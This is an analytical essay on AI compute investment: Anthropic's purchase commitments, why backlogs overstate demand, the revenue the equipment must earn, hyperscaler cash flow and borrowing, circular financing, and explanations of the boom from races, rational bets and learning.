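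A company that has just suffered from ordering too little has a strong reason to order more. Anthropic now has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and its infrastructure. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If compute took 55% of revenue, as it did in the first half of 2026, payments of $70.7 billion would require revenue of about $129 billion that year, about 60% above October's annualized rate. That looks easy given Anthropic's growth so far, but OpenAI's recent months show that growth can stop within a quarter.

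One deal shows how a revenue forecast becomes a chip order. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion program of American data centers. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Anthropic later agreed to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems for five years. A company set up for the deal then arranged to borrow $34.5 billion against the promised rent, buy the racks as they arrived in about 16 stages, and lease them to Anthropic.

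Repaying the loan in equal parts over five years would take $6.9 billion a year before interest. That was more than three-quarters of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the time of the announcement and is about a twelfth of it now. The lenders were right to expect growth, but the racks would have been on order even if revenue had stalled at $9 billion, because nobody would have known about the stall until after the contracts were signed.

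### Why a backlog is weak evidence of demand

Suppliers often support their forecasts by pointing to their backlog, the orders that customers have signed but the supplier has not yet filled. Anthropic alone must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Anthropic pays only as the three companies deliver that capacity.

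An AI lab's commitment to pay for computing capacity is good evidence that the cloud company will be paid, as long as the lab stays solvent. It is much weaker evidence that people will want the lab's models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time. Anthropic signed because it expected to grow, so anyone who cites the cloud companies' backlog of contracts to support a forecast of AI demand is counting Anthropic's forecast a second time.

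The same expected dollar also appears in several backlogs. A lab's contract goes into a cloud company's backlog, the cloud company's chip order goes into a chip maker's, and the chip maker's memory order goes into a memory maker's. Adding these backlogs together would overstate demand even if every order were firm.

Many compute contracts are not firm commitments. Anthropic's contract to use SpaceX's computing clusters is worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or up to $45 billion, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. The firm part is therefore about $4 billion.

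Shortages distort orders further because buyers ask for more than they need. Suppose customers together need 100 chips, but the supplier can make only 60 and divides them in proportion to orders. Everyone gets 60% of what they ordered. Next time they order 167, expecting to receive 60% of that, or 100. The supplier still has only 60 chips, so each buyer gets 36% of its order. If buyers correct for that as well, orders rise to 278, nearly triple the original number, although need and output haven't changed.

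A buyer can also place the same order with several suppliers and plan to cancel all but the first to deliver. When supply catches up, buyers cancel their duplicate orders at the same time, and new orders can fall below what customers use. By then, a supplier that took the 278 as real demand would have built far too much.

Published totals do not show how many current AI chip orders are duplicates. Anthropic gets computing power from three cloud providers, SpaceX and its own data center projects, but this may be ordinary caution, since the company keeps running short of capacity.

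Suppliers discourage duplicate orders by asking for prepayment. A buyer who has paid 20% up front loses that money by canceling, so ordering 100 extra chips and then canceling them costs as much as buying 20. Prepaid orders are therefore more likely to reflect what buyers expect to need, but those expectations can still be wrong. If demand disappoints, a buyer with a 20% deposit will still take delivery of any chip worth more than the remaining 80% of its price. These chips get built and installed, and the buyer bears more of the loss that would otherwise have fallen on the supplier.

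### How much revenue the equipment has to earn

Orders pay off only if the equipment eventually earns enough. Let $K$ be what it cost, $L$ its life in years, $r$ the yearly return that investors want, and $m$ the share of revenue left after running costs such as electricity and staff, but before depreciation. Each year that share has to cover the equipment's loss of value, $K/L$, and the return, $rK$. The revenue required is

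$$R = \frac{K\,(1/L + r)}{m}$$

The biggest cloud companies are spending about $800 billion in 2026. If that amount buys equipment with a five-year life, owners with a 60% margin need $800 billion × (0.2 + 0.08) / 0.6, or about $373 billion a year in revenue, to earn an 8% return. At a 50% margin they need $448 billion. These figures are somewhat high, because the formula applies the 8% return to the full purchase price even after the owners have recovered part of it. Treating the purchase as a loan with equal yearly payments gives $334 billion at a 60% margin.

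Equipment life is the least certain of these numbers. The table's last column assumes that 35% of the money buys buildings and power systems that last 20 years, so only the servers age quickly.

| Life of the servers (years) | Revenue needed if everything wears out together ($ billion a year) | Revenue needed if 35% is long-lived ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 773 | 563 |
| 3 | 551 | 419 |
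| 4 | 440 | 347 |
| 5 | 373 | 303 |
| 6 | 329 | 274 |

Storm (2025) argues in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* that chips risk becoming obsolete within two or three years because better ones keep arriving. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years. If a company spreads the cost of its servers over six years and they turn out to be worthless after three, it will overstate its profits for three years and then have to write off half the purchase price.

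A chip usually loses value long before it breaks. If rents for a chip fall 30% a year as newer chips undercut it, over five years it earns 2.8 times its first year's rent. A buyer who assumed that the first year's rent would last would expect five times, which is 80% too much. This mistake is easy to make in a shortage, because customers who cannot get new chips will pay well for old ones, as CoreWeave's customers did in November. If demand fell short, the chips would bring in less money and also go out of date sooner, so optimistic forecasts of sales and of asset life would both prove too high.

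### Can revenue catch up?

The industry planned to spend $5 trillion on data centers from 2026 to 2030. Storm argued in December 2025 that customers would not pay enough for language models' modest services to justify this spending, that the cost of running the models was rising faster than revenue, and that Chinese competition would push prices down.

Much of this argument has held up poorly in the year since. The two labs' combined revenue has more than quadrupled, and by the end of September over 11,900 customers had each generated at least $100,000 for Anthropic in the previous twelve months. Anthropic's compute costs also fell steeply as a share of revenue in the year to June, which contradicts Storm's claim about running costs, at least for that company. The third-quarter rise in those costs came largely from expensive short-term contracts. Storm's claim about prices has more support.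 According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but that was small compared with the revenue from extra usage.

Through the spring, AI labs and cloud providers had too little capacity. In April, even record capital spending was not buying enough computing power to meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Whizy Kim reported in *The great compute crunch* (2026) that paying customers were reaching their usage limits after just a few prompts. In June, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

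Sold-out capacity shows that Storm was wrong about the timing. It is weaker evidence about 2030, because shipowners and telecom carriers also saw shortages before their gluts, and because some of the buyers are spending investors' money. OpenAI, for example, had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, Tae Kim expected Anthropic to be hurt by having underestimated demand, and in the third quarter it was. But OpenAI's sales then stalled, even though it had promoted its larger computing capacity to investors as an advantage.

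Under the required-revenue formula, the dispute is about how fast revenue can grow. If servers last five years, $5 trillion of data centers would need $1.9 trillion to $2.3 trillion of revenue a year, depending on how much of the money goes into long-lived buildings. You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026. It would have to grow about 70% to 75% a year to reach the required level by the end of 2030.

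That calculation is rough. Some of the new equipment will serve advertising and ordinary cloud customers, which lowers the target for AI, but labs also have to pay for staff and other costs on top of rent, which raises it. Between August and October, the two labs' combined revenue grew fast enough to multiply by about 2.4 in a year, comfortably more than the formula requires. OpenAI's revenue did not grow in October or November.

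## How share prices and credit feed back into building

AI labs and the companies that build for them pay for much of their equipment before customers pay them, so how much they can build depends partly on what shareholders and lenders expect. Optimistic investors supply more money and companies build more, so a forecast of more computing power can come true even if the expected revenue never arrives.

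### A boom that partly justifies itself

Ricardo Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, an economist at MIT, works out when a mistaken belief can leave a lasting mark on the economy. The model starts from Tobin's q, the market value of installed capital divided by the cost of replacing it. If investors value a $10 billion data center at $12 billion, q is 1.2, and companies have a reason to build more. The capital stock $K$ grows at the rate

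$$\frac{\dot K}{K} = \psi \log q - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the share of capital that wears out each year, and $\psi$ measures how strongly investment responds to valuations. Caballero's figures use $\delta = 0.05$ and $\psi = 0.4$. With these values, the capital stock is steady when q is about 1.13 and grows about 2.3% a year when q is 1.2.

Investors overvalue capital because they believe it earns more than it does. They perceive a return $R^p$ that exceeds the actual return $R^a$ by $x$:

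$$R^p = R^a + x$$

They set prices as if today's $x$ would last forever, but they revise it as results come in. If the extra return never appears, the belief fades:

$$x_t = \frac{x_0}{1+h_0 t}$$

This is what a statistician would get by combining an initial belief with $t$ years of evidence that the extra return is zero. The initial belief counts for as much as $1/h_0$ years of evidence. Caballero starts with $x_0 = 0.05$, an imagined extra return of five percentage points a year, and $h_0 = 0.05$, so the initial belief counts for as much as 20 years of evidence. The last column shows a weaker initial belief, equivalent to two years of evidence.

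| Years without the extra return | Believed extra return, h₀ = 0.05 | Believed extra return, h₀ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

In this model, AI capital can remain in place after optimism fades. AI does work that people used to do, so more AI capital means more income for the owners of capital, who save more as they get richer. With more savings available, owners accept a lower return, and the economy can sustain a larger capital stock without any optimism. An economy that starts with little AI capital reaches that larger stock only if investors overestimate returns until enough capital is in place.

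In Caballero's numerical example, the threshold is a capital stock of about 1.28 and the starting level works out at 1.15, so the economy needs about 11% more capital. If q stayed at 1.17, that would take a little over eight years, by which time the firm belief would be 3.5 points and the weak one 1 point. The boom also needs less belief as capital accumulates, and none once the capital stock reaches the threshold. After that, share prices can fall back while the capital stock keeps growing, to about a third above its starting level.

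If the belief fades too early, valuations drop suddenly and the capital stock slowly shrinks to its old level. Wages never fall below their starting level in either case. The owners take the loss, because they paid prices based on a return that never came and cut their consumption to finance the building.

The belief in high returns from AI is therefore only partly self-fulfilling. Investors who held it are wrong about returns even when the boom succeeds, but someone who used their optimism to forecast the amount of AI capital could be right.

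### What the model takes for granted

Caballero describes the figures as illustrative and did not fit them to data, so the eight years are no guide to AI, where the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. Capital in the model also wears out at only 5% a year. Servers wear out much faster, so a successful boom in data centers would leave buildings and power lines that last a long time, but companies would have to keep replacing the chips.

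The model takes investors' optimism as given, whereas in the rules for extrapolative forecasts past growth produces it. Caballero follows only the case in which no extra return ever appears. If results beat the belief, investors would raise $x$. The result also depends on rich owners saving more. Without that, optimism would push up interest rates and leave investment unchanged, and there would be only one long-run capital stock.

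In the January 2026 version of Caballero's model, high valuations could sustain a boom as one of several equilibria, and a loss of confidence could set off a self-fulfilling crash. In the June version, accurate beliefs allow only one path from a given starting point, and that path does not take the economy to a new long-run state, so a boom requires investors to be wrong. Whether a boom is evidence of bias therefore depends on a modeling choice that data on AI have not settled.

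The same feedback makes it harder to grade forecasters. Let $D$ be what companies would build if everyone judged demand correctly, $F$ a forecast that investors believe, and $\phi$ the weight of that forecast in what companies can actually build:

$$B = (1-\phi)\,D + \phi F$$

With demand $D = 100$, a forecast $F = 150$ and $\phi = 0.4$, companies build 120. The forecast appears to be only 30 too high when compared with what was built, although it was 50 above demand. If the forecast were 60, companies would build 84, and the forecast would appear to be 24 too low instead of 40. Comparing forecasts with spending therefore understates errors in both directions, especially when builders depend heavily on outside money. From 2024 to 2026 the effect was probably small, because the biggest builders could spend their own cash and ignored the analysts who expected them to spend less.

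### Spending outgrows cash flow

The largest technology companies are losing the ability to fund their building from their own cash. Epoch AI fitted constant growth rates to the quarterly accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Cash capex grew about 70% a year, while operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment, grew about 23%. If those rates continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Changing the start date of the cash flow data moved that crossing by about a quarter either way.

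The table sets Epoch's dates for single companies beside third-quarter free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) from 第一财经's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026).

| Company | When capex would pass operating cash flow on Epoch's trends | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | mid-2026 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | first quarter of 2027 | −9.1 |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −2.1 |
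| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | +18.6 |

Oracle had already crossed, so the group as a whole crossed by the date Epoch projected. This simple trend line also held up, though only one quarter ahead, and Alphabet and Meta crossed earlier than their own trends implied. Part of Alphabet's shortfall was temporary, since it paid a $5.2 billion European fine and bought inventory for its new TPU sales business. Even so, the four companies' operating cash flow rose only 10.4% from a year earlier, according to 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支* (2026), less than half of Epoch's trend rate.

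If both trends continued for a year after capex overtook operating cash flow, the companies would have to fund 28% of their capex from other sources. After two years, the share would be 48%. They could use savings for a while. Meta, for example, has over $82 billion in cash and securities, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026).

In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to bottom out at about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. Brill runs corporate bond investments at Invesco, which may own the companies' debt. The recovery depends on slower capex growth, and Brill cites a projection that earnings before interest, tax and depreciation will grow 30% a year until 2029. A lender who relies on that projection uses the same kind of long-range growth forecast as the borrowers.

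### Borrowing from believers

Amazon has sold about $99 billion of bonds this year, including those in foreign currencies, and Alphabet about $80 billion. Meta and Oracle have sold $25 billion each, and Microsoft none. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects AI-related bond sales by hyperscalers to more than double to over $305 billion in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with high credit ratings. JPMorgan, which counts differently, puts the AI total at $368 billion this year and $450 billion next year, as 文馨 reports. It also thinks the debt market is close to its limit.

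These sums are large but so far affordable. Brill calculates that hyperscaler debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while yearly earnings, on the measure above, have risen by $323 billion. The higher earnings could support the extra debt if they last.

Companies are also raising money from shareholders. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026) reports that $10 billion of Alphabet's share sale went to Berkshire Hathaway. Meta is creating a new class of shares that it could sell without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control.

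Share prices affect such sales. A company worth $2 trillion must sell about 4% of itself to raise $85 billion, and twice as much if its shares have halved. Meta's shares fell 7% in a day in October after it reported negative free cash flow, and Alphabet's fell further. Investors had often taken big spending plans as a sign of future growth, but Brill thinks they now pay more attention to the cost. If so, the link in Caballero's model from optimism to valuations to building is weakening for these companies as they start to need it.

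A company that expects funding to become scarce has a reason to raise it early. Meta told investors that it might raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years and wanted to do so before competitors filled the available funding channels, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球投资级企业债利差创一年半新高* (2026). A surge in borrowing can therefore reflect worry about future access to credit as well as confidence in AI.

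### What tighter credit looks like

A credit spread is the extra interest a company pays over what a government pays, usually given in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). In late October, the average spread on highly rated corporate bonds worldwide reached 129 basis points, the widest since May 2025, according to 华尔街见闻. The American average was 87, below its ten-year average of about 109, and by the end of November Brill put it in the high 70s. Higher oil prices and political turmoil in France had also pushed spreads up.

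Investors are cautious about buying AI companies' bonds but eager to buy those of banks and industrial firms, according to KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*. Oracle's spreads widened, and the spread on a SpaceX bond due in 2046 reached 279 basis points in October, while the company was trying to borrow $40 billion for Nvidia chips. Jefferies analysts wrote in November that investors were becoming less willing to finance AI projects and that credit could decide when the investment cycle turns, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026).

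Higher interest alone would not stop much building. Under the earlier formula for required revenue, an owner with five-year servers and an 8% required return needs annual revenue in proportion to 0.20 for depreciation plus 0.08 for the return. Raising the return by half a percentage point increases required revenue by less than 2%, because chips lose value so fast that most of their annual cost is depreciation.

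The fraction of a project's cost that lenders will cover matters more. A builder with $20 million can build a $100 million project if lenders cover 80% of the cost, but only a $50 million project if they cover 60%. Lenders base that fraction on what they think the chips could earn from another customer, so a forecast of chip rents helps determine how many chips a small company can buy.

SiliconANGLE's *Did Nvidia's Jensen Huang just make the AI buildout too big to fail?* (2026) points out that lenders can cut this share while every chip is still rented out. In the other direction, a shortage raises rents, high rents make old chips look like safe collateral, and lenders then finance more new ones. CoreWeave recently rented out chips of a 2020 design until 2029, which is good evidence of their value during a shortage but not of what they would fetch in a glut. CoreWeave depends heavily on lenders'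 judgment. Its interest bill for the quarter it reported in August was $640 million, about a quarter of its revenue.

### Suppliers that pay their customers

Some of the money comes from the companies that sell the equipment. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and each lab rents computing power from its investors. According to Parekh, Anthropic had announced deals worth up to $517 billion by September, of which more than $300 billion were with Amazon and Google.

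*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that an ordinary investor would push a lab to spend less on computing, and that this pressure disappears when the investor also sells the computing. In fact, the pressure weakens but remains. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, the lab spends it all on that company's servers, and running those servers costs $6 billion. The cloud company has paid $6 billion for a $10 billion stake and reports $10 billion of sales. It will accept worse odds than an outside investor would, but it still loses $6 billion if the lab fails.

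The seller supplied the money behind the reported $10 billion, so the figure is not independent evidence of demand for AI. It reflects only the seller's confidence in the lab, which a forecaster already knew from the investment. Sales to the lab's own customers are better evidence. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue from outside customers was well above its spending on compute. Its commitments for later years depend on revenue it does not have yet, and Amazon and Google have a stake in the forecast of that revenue both as investors and as sellers of compute.

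Guarantees spread the same belief to more lenders. In August Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure from outside investors. Nvidia may choose to guarantee up to $125 billion of it. The financing platforms had not yet been funded, and the final agreements had not been signed. SiliconANGLE wrote that "independent capital is not independent demand," since the projects may all depend on the same few customers. If those customers disappoint, Nvidia would have to pay on its guarantees while selling fewer chips.

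The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one market has become more likely to spread to others. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that the Bank puts the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities as well as debt. The hyperscalers owe the debt in any case, but would have to pay on the guarantees only if others failed to pay.

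One way linked commitments can distort a compute forecast is by leading forecasters to count money that has not been firmly committed. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia's $500 billion would pay for about 11 gigawatts of data centers. A forecaster who added those gigawatts would be relying on unfinished agreements and might count some sites twice, since they could already be listed under their owners' names. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) notes that published totals of $800 billion to $1.15 trillion for such deals mix firm contracts with looser plans. The totals included Nvidia's $100 billion letter of intent to invest in OpenAI, which stalled in February.

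The other distortion is false confidence. Suppose that a forecaster averages $n$ estimates, each with a typical error of $\sigma$, and that any two of the errors have a correlation of $r$. The typical error of the average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\,r}{n}}$$

If four independent estimates are each off by about 30%, their average is off by about 15%. But a lab's contract, its cloud provider's backlog, the chip maker's guidance and the lender's model might all start from the lab's revenue forecast. If their errors therefore had a correlation of 0.8, the average would still be off by about 28%. The four sources would agree closely, but their agreement would be little evidence that they were accurate.

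### If the money stopped halfway

Tighter funding would affect sites differently depending on who owns them and how far along they are. Suppose a one-gigawatt site costs $14 billion for buildings and power and $30 billion for hardware. Before construction, an owner goes ahead only if it expects the finished site to be worth at least $44 billion. Once the buildings and power are in place, the owner has already spent the $14 billion, so finishing makes sense if the site will be worth more than $30 billion. An owner with plenty of cash that first valued the site at $44 billion would still finish it after cutting that estimate by up to 32%.

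A developer who needs a loan for the hardware might not be able to finish even a good site. Brill reports that lenders now prefer completed projects to ones under construction, and want faster repayment and more collateral. An unfinished site would stand empty until its owner found a tenant or sold it, perhaps to a hyperscaler at a discount. The developer would have spent about a third of the budget and produced no computing power, so a forecaster who converted dollars into compute at the usual rate would count a third of a gigawatt that did not exist. Chips the developer had ordered could go to other sites with power to spare, which would limit the loss of computing power.

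The effect would also be delayed. JPMorgan expects much of the money that companies raise in 2027 to pay for projects in 2028, because most data centers take years to build and need financing in advance. If lenders pulled back in mid-2027, sites that were already funded would keep opening, and deliveries would look normal for months. The shortfall in capacity would appear in 2028 and 2029.

More generous financing would make a bust more likely to come later. SiliconANGLE's analysts had put the chance that a broad bust begins in 2027 at 10%, and in 2030 at 20%. If Nvidia's financing platforms succeed, the 2027 chance would fall to 5% and the 2030 chance would rise to 30%, because more sites would have to find paying customers later. These figures are judgments without a model behind them, but the direction of the change fits Caballero's account, in which longer-lasting optimism leads to more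 building before investors learn what it earns.

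## Explanations that do not need biased beliefs

The boom Caballero describes happens only if investors overestimate returns. But companies could spend this much without biased beliefs because they are racing one another, AI is a risky bet worth taking, or nobody can yet know what the technology is worth. If one of these reasons explained the whole boom, forecasters would have no extrapolation to correct for.

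### A race for a few dominant positions

*The AI investment race*, a July 2026 working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, treats the boom as a contest for a few dominant positions that will bring in most of the revenue. In this contest, a company that invests more improves its own chances, partly by reducing its rivals' chances. Because each company counts its own gain and ignores its rivals' loss, together they invest more than the technology justifies.

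A simpler textbook contest shows how this can happen when everyone forecasts correctly. Suppose five equal companies invest a total of $X$, AI is then worth $W = 20\sqrt{X}$ to the five of them, and each company's share of $W$ equals its share of the spending. Their combined gain, $W - X$, is largest when they invest 100 in total and receive 200. But at that point, one more unit of spending would bring a company 1.8 units of revenue, of which 1 is new and 0.8 comes from the other four. So every company spends more until the total reaches 324. They then receive 360, and their combined gain has fallen from 100 to 36.

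More generally, if the value of AI grows in proportion to $X^\beta$ and $N$ companies compete, the ratio of actual to efficient investment is

$$\frac{X}{X^*} = \left(\frac{N-1+\beta}{N\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\beta}}$$

With five companies, the ratio is 3.2 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and 4.5 when it is 0.3. A lower $\beta$ means that extra investment creates less new value, so more of each company's return comes at its rivals' expense. A single company would invest the efficient amount.

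The BIS model adds debt and companies that own stakes in one another, and is calibrated to company accounts and disclosed deals. In it, investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level under assumptions that the BIS calls conservative, and about 3 times where demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more when prices fall. If those ratios applied to the four largest spenders' guidance for 2026, between about $240 billion and $490 billion of this year's capex would be excess. The calibration estimates how much a race would waste, without testing whether a race is the reason for the spending.

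Unlike the shipowners, companies in a race foresee what their rivals will build and build anyway. In the BIS model, companies also benefit from starting early, so they rush to commit money, often borrowed, before they know what AI will earn. That makes a bust more likely, and because AI hardware has few other uses, companies that have to sell it in a bust get low prices.

A race also leaves companies less protected against bad news. In the simple contest, suppose that AI turns out to be worth half as much as everyone reasonably expected. Companies that had invested the efficient 100 would break even, but those that had raced to 324 would lose 144. BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), a chapter of its annual economic report, applies a contest model to AI capex from 2025 to 2030. The sector's surplus shrinks as capex rises and could turn negative in adverse scenarios, such as a 50% drop in AI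 productivity combined with a partial withdrawal of financing. This surplus is revenue minus capex and debt payments, so it leaves out what customers gain when competition makes AI cheaper, and a race that is bad for the companies may be less wasteful for society.

In other models, companies overinvest knowingly. In *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026), companies often invest as much as they can afford in their AI models to stay ahead of competitors. In a model described in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, companies may keep racing to build artificial general intelligence even when they expect it to do more harm than good. A company that dropped out would still suffer from any catastrophe its rivals caused, and would give up its chance of winning.

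Companies can have sound reasons for investing in one another, too. In *Circular relationships among AI firms*, Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026) found that 55.2% of the money invested in AI companies through deals from 2021 to 2025 came from other AI companies. Deals in which the investor and the target also did business with each other made up 46.4% of the AI-to-AI total by value. They explain such deals partly by the need to secure scarce inputs and by unequal information. For example, a cloud company can see how much computing a lab uses, so it may be more willing to fund the lab than an outside lender who cannot.

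### A bet on a rare jump in productivity

Companies might also be investing the right amount. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, ask what the big spenders must believe about AI for their capex to make sense. Jessica Wachter is a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter works at the investment firm Point72.

In the model, a company adds equipment until the last unit earns just enough to cover its depreciation, assumed to be 25% a year, and the 15% return investors require. If a breakthrough makes all equipment more productive, the most profitable amount of equipment rises in proportion. The growth in equipment therefore shows how large a productivity jump companies think has happened.

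The calculation starts in 2022, when Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion. If that was just enough to replace the 25% of their equipment that wore out, they had $620 billion of it. Their capex from 2024 to 2027 should total $2,452 billion. If productivity jumped by a factor $m$ just before 2024, that money had to cover one year of replacement at the old scale, the expansion itself, and three years of replacement at the new scale:

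$$2452 = 155 + 620\,(m-1) + 3 \times 0.25 \times 620\,m$$

The solution is $m \approx 2.7$, so the companies are acting as if AI had made their equipment almost three times as productive.

About three-quarters of the $2,452 billion was a forecast when Wachter and Wachter published in June 2026. They estimated capex of $1,090 billion for 2027, although no company had issued formal guidance for that year. If capex instead stayed at their 2026 figure of $755 billion, $m$ would be about 2.4. An extrapolative spending forecast would therefore inflate the estimate of what companies believe. However, the formula also lowers the estimate by assuming that companies did all their catching up in 2024, when their spending rose every year. Wachter and Wachter calculate in their slides that moving the catch-up to the end of the period would raise $m$ to between 3.4 and 5.0.

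More basically, the method infers beliefs from spending and cannot show whether those beliefs are true. A manager who extrapolated a 2.7-fold jump in productivity from a few good years would order as many chips as one who had measured that jump correctly. If productivity had risen only 1.5-fold, equipment bought on the assumption of a 2.7-fold rise would, in the model, return about 2% a year instead of the required 15%. By this method, the fiber carriers of the late 1990s would also have seemed to know of a large jump in the productivity of their networks.

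Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their estimates of economic growth assume the companies are not, as a group, destroying value, which someone who suspects extrapolation would deny. In their slides, they write, "Either the boom comes, or this is the largest capital misallocation in history." They list three ways the belief could exceed the truth: managers could share a bubble, the technology could stop improving as expected, or each company could be acting sensibly given its rivals' plans while the industry as a whole builds too much.

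Wachter and Wachter also repeated the calculation for each company, as if each expected to be the only survivor. The implied jump is 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. They take this as a sign that the belief in a large jump does not depend on adding rivals' spending together. But if all five were responding to the same technology, the implied jumps should be closer together. The spread suggests that some of the spending, especially Oracle's, reflects hopes of a larger market share.

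For 2028 and 2029, Wachter and Wachter assume that each year brings a 50% chance of another jump of the same size the following year. They note that a rational person who has just seen one jump would raise their estimate of the odds of more, and so would a person who gives recent events too much weight. The central assumption of their forecast is therefore consistent with both extrapolative and accurate beliefs.

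### Learning what a technology is worth

Companies may not yet know whether there has been a jump, and investors still learning this can rationally bid share prices up and later down. Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi published the best-known model of this in 2009. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (Wang and Chen, 2026) draws on it to argue that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market.

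Uncertainty about growth can raise share prices. Suppose a company will pay its shareholders $1 next year, the payment will then grow at a constant rate $g$, and investors require a return $r$. The shares are worth $1/(r-g)$ dollars. If $r$ is 10% and investors are sure that $g$ is 5%, they will pay $20. If they think 2% and 8% are equally likely, the shares are worth either $12.50 or $50, and investors who care only about the average will pay about $31, even though expected growth is still 5%. If growth turns out to be 2%, the price falls by 60%, although $31 was the right price given what investors knew.

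An investor who had extrapolated past growth and felt certain of 6.8% would also have paid about $31, so we cannot tell from the price alone which kind of investor paid it. Wang and Chen connect this to the economist Eugene Fama's point that every test of whether a price is too high is also a test of the researcher's model of what the price should be.

In Pástor and Veronesi's model, prices can fall even after good news. At first only a few small companies use the new technology, so its failure would hurt few people, and investors can spread the risk across many other holdings. As evidence of its value builds up, large-scale adoption becomes more likely. The technology's risks then affect the whole economy, and investors demand a higher return for bearing them. Prices rise while good news about productivity has the larger effect and fall once the higher required return outweighs it. Investors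 do not know in advance which technologies will succeed, so they cannot foresee this rise and fall, though it may look predictable to a historian who studies only the successes.

AI may be reaching that stage. According to Wachter and Wachter, the five companies' worldwide capex equaled 0.6% of US GDP in 2022 and should equal 2.4% in 2026. In their model, AI raises the extra return that investors demand for holding shares by about 0.6 to 3 percentage points, depending partly on how much of the economy relies on AI. For the company whose 5% growth is certain, that increase would reduce the share price by 11% to 38%, even without bad news about AI.

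Wide uncertainty could also explain why lenders seem more worried than shareholders, even if neither group is wrong. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a BIS bulletin, points out that share prices have run far ahead of prices in debt markets. Suppose a company owes $100. If it will certainly be worth $150, the debt is worth $100 and the shares $50. If it is equally likely to be worth nothing or $300, the debt is worth $50 on average and the shares $100. The company's average value is the same in both cases, but greater uncertainty makes the shares worth more and the debt less.

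In the theory of rational bubbles, people knowingly overpay for an asset because they expect to sell it for more. If buyers require a 10% return and the bubble has a 20% chance of bursting completely each year, the overpriced part must grow by 37.5% each year it survives. Buyers then earn 10% on average, but their returns are much higher until the crash.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

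All these accounts allow for high spending and high share prices, so researchers have to look elsewhere for differences.

| Evidence | Extrapolative beliefs | Race | Rational bet | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast errors | Forecasts too high after strong growth, in a predictable way | No predictable errors | Zero on average, but possibly too high for many years in a row | No predictable errors, and smaller ones as evidence builds up |
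| Expected and actual returns on shares | Investors expect high returns and get low ones | Normal returns, if investors allow for the waste | Expected returns correct on average | Expected returns correct on average |
| Company insiders | Believe their forecasts and keep their own shares | Would prefer that everyone built less | Believe in the bet but know that it may fail | Change their minds at about the same pace as outsiders |
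| Companies with nothing to win in a race | Overbuild too | Invest as usual | Invest if AI makes their own equipment more productive | Start small and expand if results are good |

The record of AI capex forecasts is the closest anyone has come to running the first test on AI data. Analysts' forecasts for 2024, 2025 and 2026 were too low, which counts against extrapolation by analysts at short horizons. But this doesn't distinguish between the other three explanations, since an escalating race, a surprise jump in productivity and gradual learning could each have led analysts to forecast too little spending. It is also weak evidence about the beliefs of executives, who decided the spending.

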